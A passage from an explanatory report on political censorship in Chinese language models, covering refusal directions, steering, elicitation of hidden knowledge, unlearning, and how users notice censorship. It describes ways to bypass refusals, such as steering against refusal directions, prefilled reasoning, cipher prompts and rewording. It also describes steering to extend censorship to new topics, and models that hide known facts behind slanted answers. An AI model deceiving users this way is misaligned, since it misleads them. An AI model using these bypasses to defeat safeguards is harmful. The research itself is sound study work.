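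Two other models, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, had a similar arrangement in different places. A less complete search of nine more models identified candidates but did not establish that they work the same way. Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, the other main component of each layer supplied about 23% of the direct push towards refusal on a varied set of questions, and about 61% on a set concentrated on one topic.

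The effects on generated text were much less tidy. To measure them, Frank had Phi-4-mini respond to harmful requests and asked human raters to judge whether each response was a refusal:

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
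| A different group of 26 heads | 14 |

Altering the gate made almost no difference, but altering ten heads in different layers removed most refusals. In Gemma-2-2B, even altering all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. These behavioural tests measured safety refusals, so they are indirect evidence about political censorship. They suggest that no single component turns censorship on or off, and that a component can matter in internal measurements without much effect on what a user reads.

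A cipher experiment supports the order of events in the detection account. Frank taught the models a letter-substitution code in the prompt, then asked questions in it. The signal that accompanies sensitive or harmful subjects fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B and by 88% in Phi-4-mini, and the models mostly treated the text as a puzzle to decode instead of refusing. When Frank inserted the gate's output from the uncoded question into Phi-4-mini, an automatic count found refusals in 58 of 120 responses, up from none. The same insertion failed completely in Qwen3-8B. In Phi-4-mini, at least, refusal depends on a signal reaching the gate in time, and the coded question did not produce that signal.

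### Reasoning that never starts

Researchers can also look for censorship in the reasoning that some models write out. Cyberey and Evans tested three small models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to imitate R1. On sensitive subjects, these models often opened the reasoning section and closed it without writing anything.

The researchers used 1,455 questions that others had compiled as likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. For comparison, they used 513 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones.

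| Model size (parameters) | Skipped reasoning: harmless | Skipped reasoning: harmful | Skipped reasoning: sensitive | Sensitive: refused | Sensitive: skipped reasoning, no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 2.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| 32 billion | 1.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% | 43.6% | 33.2% |

When the models refused a politically sensitive question, they almost always did so without reasoning first. The largest model refused 26% of harmful requests, but it reasoned before nine out of ten of those refusals, and the reasoning sometimes included a statement that the request might break its guidelines. This is good evidence that these models handle political subjects and harmful requests differently.

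The last column matters more for detecting censorship. In at least a third of the answers to sensitive questions, the model skipped its reasoning but didn't use a standard refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often followed the government's position. Refused questions tended to involve controversial historical events or criticism of leaders, while those answered without reasoning more often challenged China's territorial claims.

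Skipped reasoning is also unusually easy to measure, because the model's first token after opening the reasoning section is usually either one line break, which begins the reasoning, or two, which end it. Cyberey and Evans weighted each hidden state by the difference between the probabilities of these two tokens and computed a direction for skipping the reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a hidden state's position along this direction closely tracked the probability of skipping.

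Steering against the direction made the model reason and often made it answer. Asked why the Tiananmen Square incident is taboo, the steered model listed reasons that included political suppression and government censorship. Besides releasing facts, steering changed the model's political judgement about Taiwan. Without steering, the model upheld the One-China principle. At a moderate strength it called the issue complex, and at a higher strength it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. The method does not identify any strength as neutral, and the example suggests that steered answers do not simply reveal what the model "really" knows or thinks.

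The experiment also doesn't show whether skipping the reasoning causes the censorship or just accompanies it, because steering alters the hidden states that produce the answer as well as those that start the reasoning. In Qiu and colleagues' test, the full R1 reasoned about some sensitive subjects and then left them out of its answer. An empty reasoning section is therefore a useful warning sign in these small models, but an answer can still be censored when the reasoning is present.

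### Decensoring a larger model

*Refusal Steering*, from the company Multiverse Computing, tested a more elaborate method on Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model ten times the size of Qwen3-8B. Another language model first scored five answers to each question from −1 for compliance to +1 for refusal. The researchers then computed a direction from the questions the model refused and those it answered.

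The basic calculation is

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ is the average hidden state for refused questions, and μ₀ is the average for answered ones. Σ measures how much the hidden states of answered questions vary, and λ is a small constant (0.01) that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives less weight to differences in parts of the hidden state that vary a lot. For example, suppose the averages differ by 3 in one number and by 1 in another, and the two numbers vary independently with variances of 9 and 0.5. Dividing each difference by its variance plus λ gives about 0.33 and 1.96, so the direction relies mainly on the second number. The best version also gave more weight to clear refusals and measured hidden states relative to the average for borderline questions.

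Steering against this direction in 16 layers cut refusals on 340 politically sensitive questions from 92.35% to 23.82%. The model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, the same as before. Steering also lowered accuracy on a set of hard engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, although accuracy on school maths hardly changed.

*Refusal Steering* defines "refusal" very broadly. Its scoring instructions list 12 kinds, including official propaganda, pretended ignorance, vague answers and nonsense. This explains an apparent conflict with Frank, who found that newer Qwen models had stopped refusing. Frank counts slanted answers separately, while *Refusal Steering* counts them as refusals. Both findings are consistent with Qwen models answering most sensitive questions by repeating the official line.

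The broad definition prevents a method from scoring well just by replacing apologies with propaganda. The researchers publish examples of balanced answers and argue that the model still holds substantial knowledge of the censored subjects. But they didn't measure factual accuracy, and a lower refusal rate alone can't show how much of what the model then wrote was true.

### Where the studies disagree

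Experiments have given different results on whether political censorship is separate from safety training. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found that the political direction and the safety direction were almost at right angles, with a cosine of at most about 0.06. But *Refusal Steering* found that reducing political refusals to about a third in two Qwen models of 4 billion parameters also cut their refusals of harmful requests, from 99% to 55% in one model and from 98% to 78% in the other. The researchers suspect that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, while large ones represent different kinds separately.

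Size may partly explain the difference, but the two studies also used different comparisons. Frank compared sensitive questions with neutral ones, which mostly captures the subject. *Refusal Steering* compared refused questions with answered ones, which also captures the response. A direction for refusing should overlap more with safety refusals than a direction for Chinese politics would. This could also help explain why Frank's intervention made Qwen3-8B lose track of events, while the method in *Refusal Steering* appears to have left knowledge available.

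In Frank's measurements, the similarity between the political and safety directions depended heavily on the prompts used. In an early layer of GLM-4-9B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.93 with one set of political questions and 0.16 with a broader set. For Yi, an early estimate from eight pairs of safety prompts was 0.83, and a later one from 120 pairs was 0.06. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs. One such cosine is not enough to show that a company built political censorship on top of its safety training.

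The studies also differ on where in the model the censorship is located. Frank found that ablation worked best about 40–65% of the way through the layers. In *Refusal Steering*, the hidden states in layer 42, a deep layer, correlated most strongly with refusal, at 0.835. These results are compatible if the middle layers determine the response and the later layers produce it. Hidden states would then predict refusal best in the late layers, where changing them has less effect. The two studies used different models, though, and nobody has tested this explanation on both.

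A single direction can be spread across thousands of numbers, just as the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) in the earlier worked example uses two numbers out of three. *Refusal Steering* notes that the ten largest numbers in its direction account for only 1.9% of the total, and presents this as a complication for Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls refusal, but the two results are compatible. The head experiments in *How Alignment Routes* are better evidence against a single control, because only changes across several layers removed most refusals.

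### Turning the censorship up

Three of these studies also reversed the experiment and tried to make a model more restrictive, which is closer to what a censor would do. Cyberey and Evans made models refuse harmless requests on any subject. *Refusal Steering* added its direction to Qwen3-Next-80B instead of subtracting it, then tested the model on questions about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing, and on 100 ordinary prompts for comparison.

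Without steering, the model refused 25% of the political questions. The researchers raised this to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary prompts, and to 72% with a modest increase in refusals of ordinary prompts. When they tried to reach 100%, the model refused most ordinary prompts too and became largely unusable. These figures may overstate how well steering works, because the scoring counts nonsense as refusal. Steering that damaged the model so much that it answered political questions with nonsense would therefore count as a success.

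The researchers suggest that a reliable version would need more carefully chosen training questions or conditional steering that acts only when a subject comes up. As tested, the method missed more than a quarter of political questions, so it would fail China's test for questions that a model should refuse, which requires a 95% refusal rate. The experiment targeted politics in general. A narrower subject might be easier to separate from ordinary conversation, or it might be harder to find a clean direction for it.

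In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank ran a test more specific to Chinese censorship, adding Qwen3-8B's political direction while the model processed harmless comparison questions for 15 sensitive subjects. The model began to refuse some of them. At the highest strength, it refused 75% of those matched with Xinjiang or with internal Party politics, and half of those matched with internet censorship. It never refused the ones matched with Hong Kong or Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, but gave slanted answers instead. Each subject had only eight questions, and AI judges labeled the responses.

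This suggests that an operator could extend a model's existing censorship to new subjects by triggering the policy it has already learned, with no further training. The operator would have less control over the result, since the same signal produced refusals on some subjects and slanted answers on others. The method also requires the model to have learned such a policy. Yi-1.5-9B might have very little of one to trigger, since it detected sensitive questions but rarely refused them.

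## How well each kind of censorship resists circumvention

Someone trying to get around a model's censorship may have only a chat window, or may have the model's weights on their own computer. People with the weights decide what software runs alongside the model, so some restrictions on chat users don't apply to them.

### What a download leaves out

Downloading a model normally avoids the provider's output filter and run-time steering, which run on the provider's servers. Censorship from training or from edits to the weights stays in the model, though it can still be changed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* concludes that DeepSeek-R1's censorship is neither a removable layer over the model nor a permanent part of it.

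Researchers have long downloaded models to get past the filters. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared copies of four Chinese models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with the versions regulators had approved for use in China. But a local copy can still give official answers. For China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), researchers ran Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a model derived from DeepSeek's, on their own machine. The model called Taiwan an integral part of Chinese territory.

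Censorship stays with a published model only if the developer builds it into the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can alter them. A developer that keeps its weights private can combine every censorship method and change any of them quickly. Many people use open models through another company's servers, where the developer's filter may be missing but the host can add its own.

### Getting around a hosted service

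Rewording a question eventually got past every block in Ablove and colleagues' tests, and asking again often got past the filters on answers.

How well trained censorship works also depends on how a question is worded. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported on informal tests of Alibaba's Qwen 2 in 2024. The model gave the official position when asked about Taiwan's political status, but described Taiwan as a self-governed entity when asked for general information about it.

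Switching languages can also get around censorship, though not predictably. The Qwen 2 tests found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, while most later studies of Chinese models found more censorship in Chinese. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news report from the anoni.net community, describes tests of the Qwen3 models by SpeechMap, a public research project. The models' censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and patchy in Finnish. A developer who trains a model to refuse in a few languages can't assume it will also refuse in others.

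Run-time steering resisted circumvention better than a written ban in Wu and colleagues' tests. This is probably because a chat user can tell a model to disregard an instruction but can't remove a change to its hidden states by prompting.

Steering that acts only on certain subjects still has to detect them. Frank's letter code weakened the signal for sensitive subjects in Qwen3-8B, so a steering rule that relied on that signal might well miss coded questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether steering on a political subject holds up against users determined to get around it.

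The operator of a hosted service can also limit what users send. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, showed that a DeepSeek model may discuss a forbidden subject in detail if a user supplies the opening words of its reasoning. This works only if the service lets users write part of the model's reply. Anthropic's developer interface allowed this at the time, but most popular interfaces, including those for OpenAI's and Google's models, did not. Users who run downloaded weights themselves can always do it.

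### How much a censored model still knows

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) is the most detailed test of elicitation on politically censored models. Earlier experiments mostly used models that researchers had trained to keep a secret, and such models may hide information in an unusually simple way. This study used models whose developers had censored them for their own reasons.

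The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, the banned Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B all 960 questions five times each and kept the 100 it answered least accurately. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for testing.

The researchers also needed a list of facts to look for, so they had GPT-4.1-mini, which answers accurately on these subjects, answer each question 20 times. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three answers and a second model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols of the Tiananmen protests, for example, the facts included candles and the photograph of the man who stood in front of the tanks.

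Each censored model then answered every question ten times, and another AI model checked the answers against the list. A fact counted as recovered if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. For example, a fact counted if three answers stated it correctly, two contradicted it and five left it out.

The methods fell into a few families:

- asking the model to be honest, or showing it unrelated questions with truthful answers first
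- supplying the start of a reply, or having the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format
- retraining the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China
- removing the refusal direction from the weights, or steering the model towards honesty.

Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller Alibaba model, included 26% of the facts without intervention and 73% after the honesty training. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the extra facts must already have been in the model. This increase is much better evidence of hidden knowledge than a fall in refusals.

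Casademunt and colleagues also found that some methods worked without encouraging honesty. Filling the conversation with unrelated questions and answers made the models more truthful, even when those examples had nothing to do with truthfulness. The benefit peaked at 16 truthful examples. Training on ordinary chat examples also helped. The researchers suspect that these methods interfere with the model's ability to withhold information, perhaps because censorship training concentrated on short conversations or because later training partly undid it.

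When the researchers trained on the same chat questions but with answers written by DeepSeek, honesty went down instead. Someone who retrains a censored model for an unrelated purpose could therefore weaken or strengthen its censorship without meaning to.

The best methods that don't require changing the weights also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which all started with honesty scores below 30 out of 100. With these methods, the models gave more of the facts, refused less often and made fewer false statements. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to protect trained censorship from circumvention.

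No method removed every false answer, and some failed. Having the model write the user's next message had exposed secrets in earlier experiments, but here it made the results worse. Supplying the start of a reply made Qwen3-VL-8B contradict the facts more often. Features from a sparse autoencoder mostly reflected words already in the text.

The 73% figure is also more useful to an investigator than to an ordinary user, because it comes from combining ten answers and comparing them with a list of facts that the user wouldn't have. A user who got a true account in six answers and the official account in four would have to decide which to believe, though the censored models themselves were fairly good at recognising false answers.

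The researchers preferred questions that drew both true and false answers. They left out questions that the models always refused, where they expected removing the refusal direction to work best. Their ranking of methods is therefore better evidence about slanted and false answers than about flat refusals.

### Modified models and who tested them

Someone with the weights can also weaken refusals directly. Cyberey and Evans steered eight models against refusal and measured each model's average probability of refusing a set of harmful requests. Across the models, this ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 before steering and from 0.02 to 0.16 after. Those were safety refusals, but several companies have since released models with political censorship reduced in the weights, so their users don't need to steer them.

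Most of the published results come from the companies that made the changes:

| Company | Original model | Company's test | Censored or slanted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 500 questions of its own | 46.6% | 4.0% |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | 803 questions of its own, from English-language sources | 22% | 0.9% |

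The first two rows come from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. As of 1 November 2026, it had found no independent replication of either company's results. Both companies gain attention from a successful result, and Hirundo also sells services to evaluate and repair open-weight models.

Interpretic used the sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set and had an AI model judge the answers. Censored answers fell from 98 to 4. The company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code. It hasn't named the judge or said whether people checked any of the judgements. It warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong, so the result is good evidence that the model now answers questions on these subjects, but not that its answers are accurate.

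Hirundo studied a model that wrote less secure code when its instructions named a US defence contractor as the client than when they named a Chinese one. It used what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is further training to make a model drop a particular behaviour. Hirundo reports that the modified model no longer showed the main differences, but in one comparison it still wrote less secure code for the US contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo can't tell whether anyone introduced the problem on purpose.

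Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) gives more detail on how the company measured its model. An AI judge compared each answer with two to four facts from a dated source and had to quote a phrase before marking an answer as propaganda. The judge wasn't told which model had written the answer. The company also removed training questions that overlapped with the test.

Propaganda nearly disappeared from Arete's answers, but the score for facts rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5. An answer that states three of four facts and misses one scores 4, while an answer that denies any of them scores 0. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from fewer official denials rather than more facts. Nous Research also used another model, Inkling, as a teacher, and Inkling scored 3.96 on the same test. Arete may have learned some facts from Inkling, so the improvement doesn't measure how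 much knowledge was suppressed in the original model.

Interpretic found that 86.7% of the model's answers were censored, while Nous Research found that 22% of answers from the same model were slanted. Their questions probably explain much of the gap. Interpretic asked in Chinese about politically sensitive subjects, while Nous Research also asked about education, markets and the environment. Nous Research also counted only answers that adopted the official account as propaganda, so a plain refusal would lower only the fact score. The company says it aims to reinforce Western values, which goes further than removing censorship because it gives the model a new set of preferences. Users who want neither government's views will have to check for both.

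A hobbyist's release, *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, had much less success with the same model. Training data that had brought a model from the earlier Qwen3.6 line to 18 correct answers out of 18 on Chinese political subjects raised Qwen3.8-27B only from 10 to 12. The model still failed on Tiananmen, Falun Gong and Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader who lost his post in 1989. This is only a hint that newer models may be harder to decensor, because it rests on one person's test of 18 questions. The two companies' results suggest that a different method can still work.

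### Censorship that came back

Outsiders have tested a version of *R1 1776*, which the AI search company Perplexity made by retraining DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censorship. It had trouble finding accurate answers and didn't disclose the source of those it used for training.

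Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human and AI judges. It described the model as free of Chinese Communist Party censorship and as good at maths and reasoning as the original.

Rager and colleagues then tested a 70-billion-parameter version in two forms, one with its weights stored at the usual 16-bit precision and one compressed to 8 bits per weight, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs. The 16-bit model answered questions on ten groups of topics that the compressed model refused. When asked about Tiananmen, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and apologised, as DeepSeek's own models do.

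A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the public had been using the compressed model on the company's service, although Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Compression only rounds the weights, so it can't have taught the model anything about Chinese politics. The tendency to refuse must have survived the retraining in a form that the original tests didn't trigger. This gives critics of censorship a reason to test the exact copy that people will use. It is also modestly encouraging for censors, since training that seems to have removed a restriction may only have hidden it.

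### Models trained on a censored model's answers

Instead of using a censored model's weights, a developer can train a different model on its answers, a process called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports on an experiment by CTGT, a company that sells customised models. CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it.

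The censorship didn't carry over to the new model. DeepSeek's model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's response described evidence that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why this happened.

Censorship can carry over to a distilled model. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter R1 model by training Meta's Llama on R1's output, and Rager and colleagues found that the new model refused questions on Chinese political subjects that Llama answered. The difference from CTGT's model may be that DeepSeek included more political questions in the training data, while CTGT had financial work in mind, but nobody has tested this explanation. Casademunt and colleagues report that the same DeepSeek model makes far fewer false statements than the full R1, possibly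 because Llama was uncensored. Distillation seems to have passed on the refusals more fully than the false statements.

### When the knowledge is gone

All these methods work only if the model has learned the suppressed facts. A censor could instead try to remove those facts from the weights, so that there would be nothing to elicit.

Deleting a concept's direction from the weights is partly resistant to circumvention. Someone who downloads the edited model can't restore the lost information just by steering along the same direction, because steering adds the same amount to every hidden state, whatever the text is about. But the model may carry related information along other directions, and retraining could teach it to use them. Anyone who saved a copy of the model from before the edit can also go back to that copy.

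Unlearning is meant to go further, but it often leaves knowledge behind. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, using a method that resembles the honesty training. They retrained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on the others, which nobody could have guessed from the first group. The retraining brought back 88% of the model's original accuracy on the second group, which shouldn't have happened if unlearning had erased those facts.

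The test suggests a serious problem for a censor who publishes weights, though it didn't concern political events. Someone who knows a few facts about a suppressed event might retrain the model on those facts and recover others they didn't know. A chat user can't retrain the model, so unlearning could still work reasonably well on a hosted service.

Image generators have the same weakness. Developers have tried to erase artists' styles, people's faces and sexual content from them. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these methods and recovered the erased concepts without changing the models' weights. It did this by searching for an artificial word, in the form of a list of numbers, that would make the model draw the erased concept.

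The search used example images, so the artificial word could have carried a little information about the concept. But the word consists of only a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, far too few to teach a model to paint in a particular style, so the model must already have had most of that ability. The erasure had mainly broken the link between the concept's ordinary name and the model's ability to draw it. Similarly, a language model that no longer responds to an event's name might still respond to another description of the event.

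Filtering the training data is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models still did poorly on that subject after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after the original training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

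This is the best evidence that any kind of suppression can withstand someone who has the weights, but censoring political history is different. Biological weapons require a lot of technical knowledge that is hard to rebuild, while the main facts about a massacre fit on a page. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation, and a politically filtered model could presumably do the same with a news article.

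Filtering on this scale would also be hard for an event that people mention in books, biographies and travel guides, and China's standard allows some forbidden content in each source of training data. The facts recovered from Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that its developers left most of the relevant knowledge in the model. The elicitation test doesn't show whether the facts it failed to recover were missing from the model or just better hidden.

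## Whether users notice

Users can get around censorship only if they suspect that something is missing. Political scientists have studied for more than a decade how people react to censorship on the Chinese internet. Their evidence concerns websites and blogs, so applying it to chatbots takes some inference.

### A sudden block

In September 2014, protests over planned election rules began in Hong Kong. On 29 September, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland, apparently to keep pictures of the protests from spreading. People could still reach it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. Within a day, an app called VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. In a sample of Instagram posts tagged with a mainland location, the number of people posting each day fell from about 6,400 to 3,400, so roughly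 half were still posting.

The VPNs also gave users access to the other sites the firewall blocked. Twitter had been blocked since 2009, but on the day of the Instagram block the rate of new accounts from the mainland jumped by more than 600%. More people also read blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia, including pages about the 1989 crackdown. Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes users who came for pictures of pop stars and soon moved on to banned political material. Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, calls sudden and visible censorship an "Achilles heel" of the government's usual approach.

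Most of these people wanted Instagram back and weren't protesting against censorship. Fewer people used Instagram after the block than before. If a chatbot stopped working altogether, its users might also look for a VPN. But a chatbot that avoids one historical event still helps with homework and recipes, so few people have a reason to look elsewhere.

### Slow pages and error messages

The government's usual approach is less abrupt. Roberts (2014), in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, distinguishes three methods of controlling information. Fear relies on the threat of punishment. Friction makes information slower or more awkward to reach, and flooding makes the information the government prefers so easy to find that it crowds out the rest. Roberts told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious.

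Google's decline in China is Roberts's main example of friction. After Google stopped censoring its search results in 2010, the government slowed the company's services, and only about a quarter of Gmail requests worked. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25% in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed in China in 2010 had switched to Chinese services, and many didn't know that the government had caused the delays. A minority knew and kept using Google as a protest. The slowdown may not explain the whole decline, because some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu.

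In the summer of 2013, Roberts tested reactions to visible censorship more directly. She gave 150 students at two Beijing universities a list of blog posts and five minutes to read whatever interested them. The posts covered protests against chemical plants, protests in Hong Kong, a rape case involving an official's son, and fears of an economic crisis. When some students first opened a post on one randomly chosen topic, they got the error page that blog hosts show for removed posts.

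Those students were more likely than the others to pick another post on the same topic next, and they opened more posts about it overall. They were also more likely to say that the government should censor less. Ordinary bloggers didn't seem easily frightened either. Roberts found that after bloggers lost a political post to censorship, the political share of their writing fell by only about 1%.

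About two-thirds of the students blamed the error page on government censorship. The page's effect was strongest among them and wasn't statistically significant among students who blamed a technical fault or thought the blogger had deleted the post. For chatbots, this is the most useful result in the study, because it suggests that missing information makes people curious mainly when they recognise censorship. It is also one of the weaker results, because Roberts randomised the error page but not the students' explanations for it, and students who recognise censorship may be more interested in politics to begin with. The group that blamed something else was also small enough that a real effect could have gone undetected.

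A filter that deletes an answer on screen is visible, like an error page. Suppression inside the model is more like a slowed-down Google, because the user can easily blame something else for the result. It may be even harder to notice, because a slow page annoys people, while a fluent answer seems to give them what they asked for.

### Uncensored access that few students used

People who know about censorship may still not look for what it hides. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015. They set aside the 331 who already used software to get past the firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest 18 months of free access to a fast service that bypassed the firewall and normally cost $25 a month.

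As encouragement, some of the students also received newsletters introducing foreign news sites for the first two months, then four short quizzes over the next two. The quizzes paid $2.50 for each correct answer, and students could find the answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

Without encouragement, only 55% of students activated the service. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account in the same period activated it within a week. Among those who actively used the uncensored connection, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites. The newsletters made little difference, but the quizzes raised reading of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week among students who had activated the service, and students kept reading after the payments stopped.

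Fear doesn't seem to explain the lack of interest. Chen and Yang argue that a few dollars would not have overcome serious fear of the government. The students also knew that the service logged their browsing, and 77% of the men and 62% of the women still used it to visit pornographic sites. More likely, students underestimated what foreign news would offer them. After some exposure to it, they trusted it more, and about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew their access.

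Reading uncensored news taught students about censored events, lowered their expectations for China's economic growth, and made them more sceptical of the government. Readers can know that news is censored without knowing what was removed. Chen and Yang note that students had already been moderately aware of censorship and bias but couldn't fully correct for them.

The news also spread slowly. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about that event correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, giving all students free access and encouragement spread sensitive news through the whole student population, but giving many more students free access did not.

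These were unusually privileged students, and 24% dropped out before the final survey. Consulting a second chatbot also takes less effort than starting to read a foreign newspaper, so chatbot users may be less reluctant to check an answer than the experiment suggests. But almost all the students understood the purpose of the tool they were given, whereas someone using a censored chatbot may not know there is anything to check.

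### Fewer refusals, more slant

If visible censorship attracts attention, a censor has a reason to replace refusals with answers. Frank found such a change across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model answered 16 Chinese-language questions, two on each of eight sensitive subjects. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts).

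| Model | Release | Refused, of 16 | Refusal rate | Average slant when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 0% | 5.00 |

The fall in the refusal rate from 25% to zero amounts to four answers, so the rates are less precise than they look. The judge also tagged two of the 16 answers from Qwen3.5-9B, both short censorship scripts, as resembling refusals. Refusals rose before they fell, so the table doesn't show a steady trend, and Frank calls the pattern suggestive.

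The slant scores come from a single judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nobody checked the perfect scores against human ratings. AI judges in Frank's tests labeled answers politically evasive more often than people did, so the scores may be too high. But answers about comparable Western events scored about 1, so the judge wasn't giving everything high marks. The averages also leave out refused questions. If Qwen3-8B refused the questions that would have drawn its most slanted answers, its score of 4.83 is too low and the rise to 5.00 may mean little.

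The newest models no longer gave the plain refusals that could have alerted a user. This change is clearer than the change in slant, which was already high in 2024, when Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.33.

A slant that scores 5 isn't necessarily hard to notice. Frank wrote these 16 questions in an accusatory or provocative tone, and someone who asks an accusatory question about Tiananmen already knows roughly what happened there and will probably recognise a flat denial. A milder slant in the answer to a neutral question may score lower but be more misleading to someone who knows nothing about the event.

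Questions that don't seem sensitive give users even less reason for suspicion. In February 2026, China Media Project published a test in which researchers asked Qwen3, "What is China's international reputation?" The response contained praise for China's renewable energy, overseas infrastructure programme and poverty reduction, and a claim that the world viewed the country increasingly positively, but nothing unfavourable. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, views of China around the world were broadly negative, though improving.

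The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. They wrote that the model needed to remember what its training had taught it to say about China, then added the number 1 to prompt a list. Qwen3 listed rules such as staying positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism, and it gave the same list on repeated attempts. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, it listed rules requiring neutral and objective language. For a question about China's reputation on human rights, the list also included a rule to avoid direct references to Western countries or their standards.

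Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* reported that the researchers had got Qwen3 to lay out its "internal parameters", which overstates the result. The planted opening stated that the model had rules, so the model may have generated plausible ones. The contrast between countries is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the country's name. It suggests that Qwen3 has learned to treat China more favourably, whether or not anyone at Alibaba wrote a list of rules. Some of the positive answers also came after the planted opening, so ordinary users may get more balanced ones. China Media Project says it is still testing the method.

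### Four kinds of missing answer

Censorship looks different to a user depending on where the operator applies it. The main differences are how easily the user can find an innocent explanation for the result and what might make them doubt that explanation.

| Case | What the user sees | Innocent explanation | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked answer | Text that vanishes, or an error message | A technical fault | The same question fails again while others work |
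| Refusal | An apology or a change of subject | A safety rule, or a gap in the model's knowledge | The question is plainly harmless |
| Slanted answer | A fluent reply that seems complete | A fair summary of the facts | The user knows something the answer left out |
| Missing knowledge | A vague or mistaken reply | The kind of error every chatbot makes | Mistakes that cluster on one subject |

Censorship is hardest to mistake for something else when an answer vanishes while the user is reading it. Refusals are more ambiguous. When Reporters Without Borders asked Chinese chatbots about the life of the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, one stock reply said that the chatbot couldn't answer "for the time being" and suggested changing the subject. "For the time being" sounds like a temporary fault, but the suggestion to change the subject is an odd response to a biographical question.

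Users have much less evidence of censorship when a model answers but leaves something out than when it refuses. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models gave shorter answers than American ones on average, even after they excluded refusals. A user who sees only the shorter answer can't compare it with a fuller one. For example, Pan and Xu required a correct answer about Gao Yu, a Chinese journalist whom the authorities arrested, to mention both her profession and her arrest. An answer that described only her career would fail their test, but it could look complete to someone who had never heard of her.

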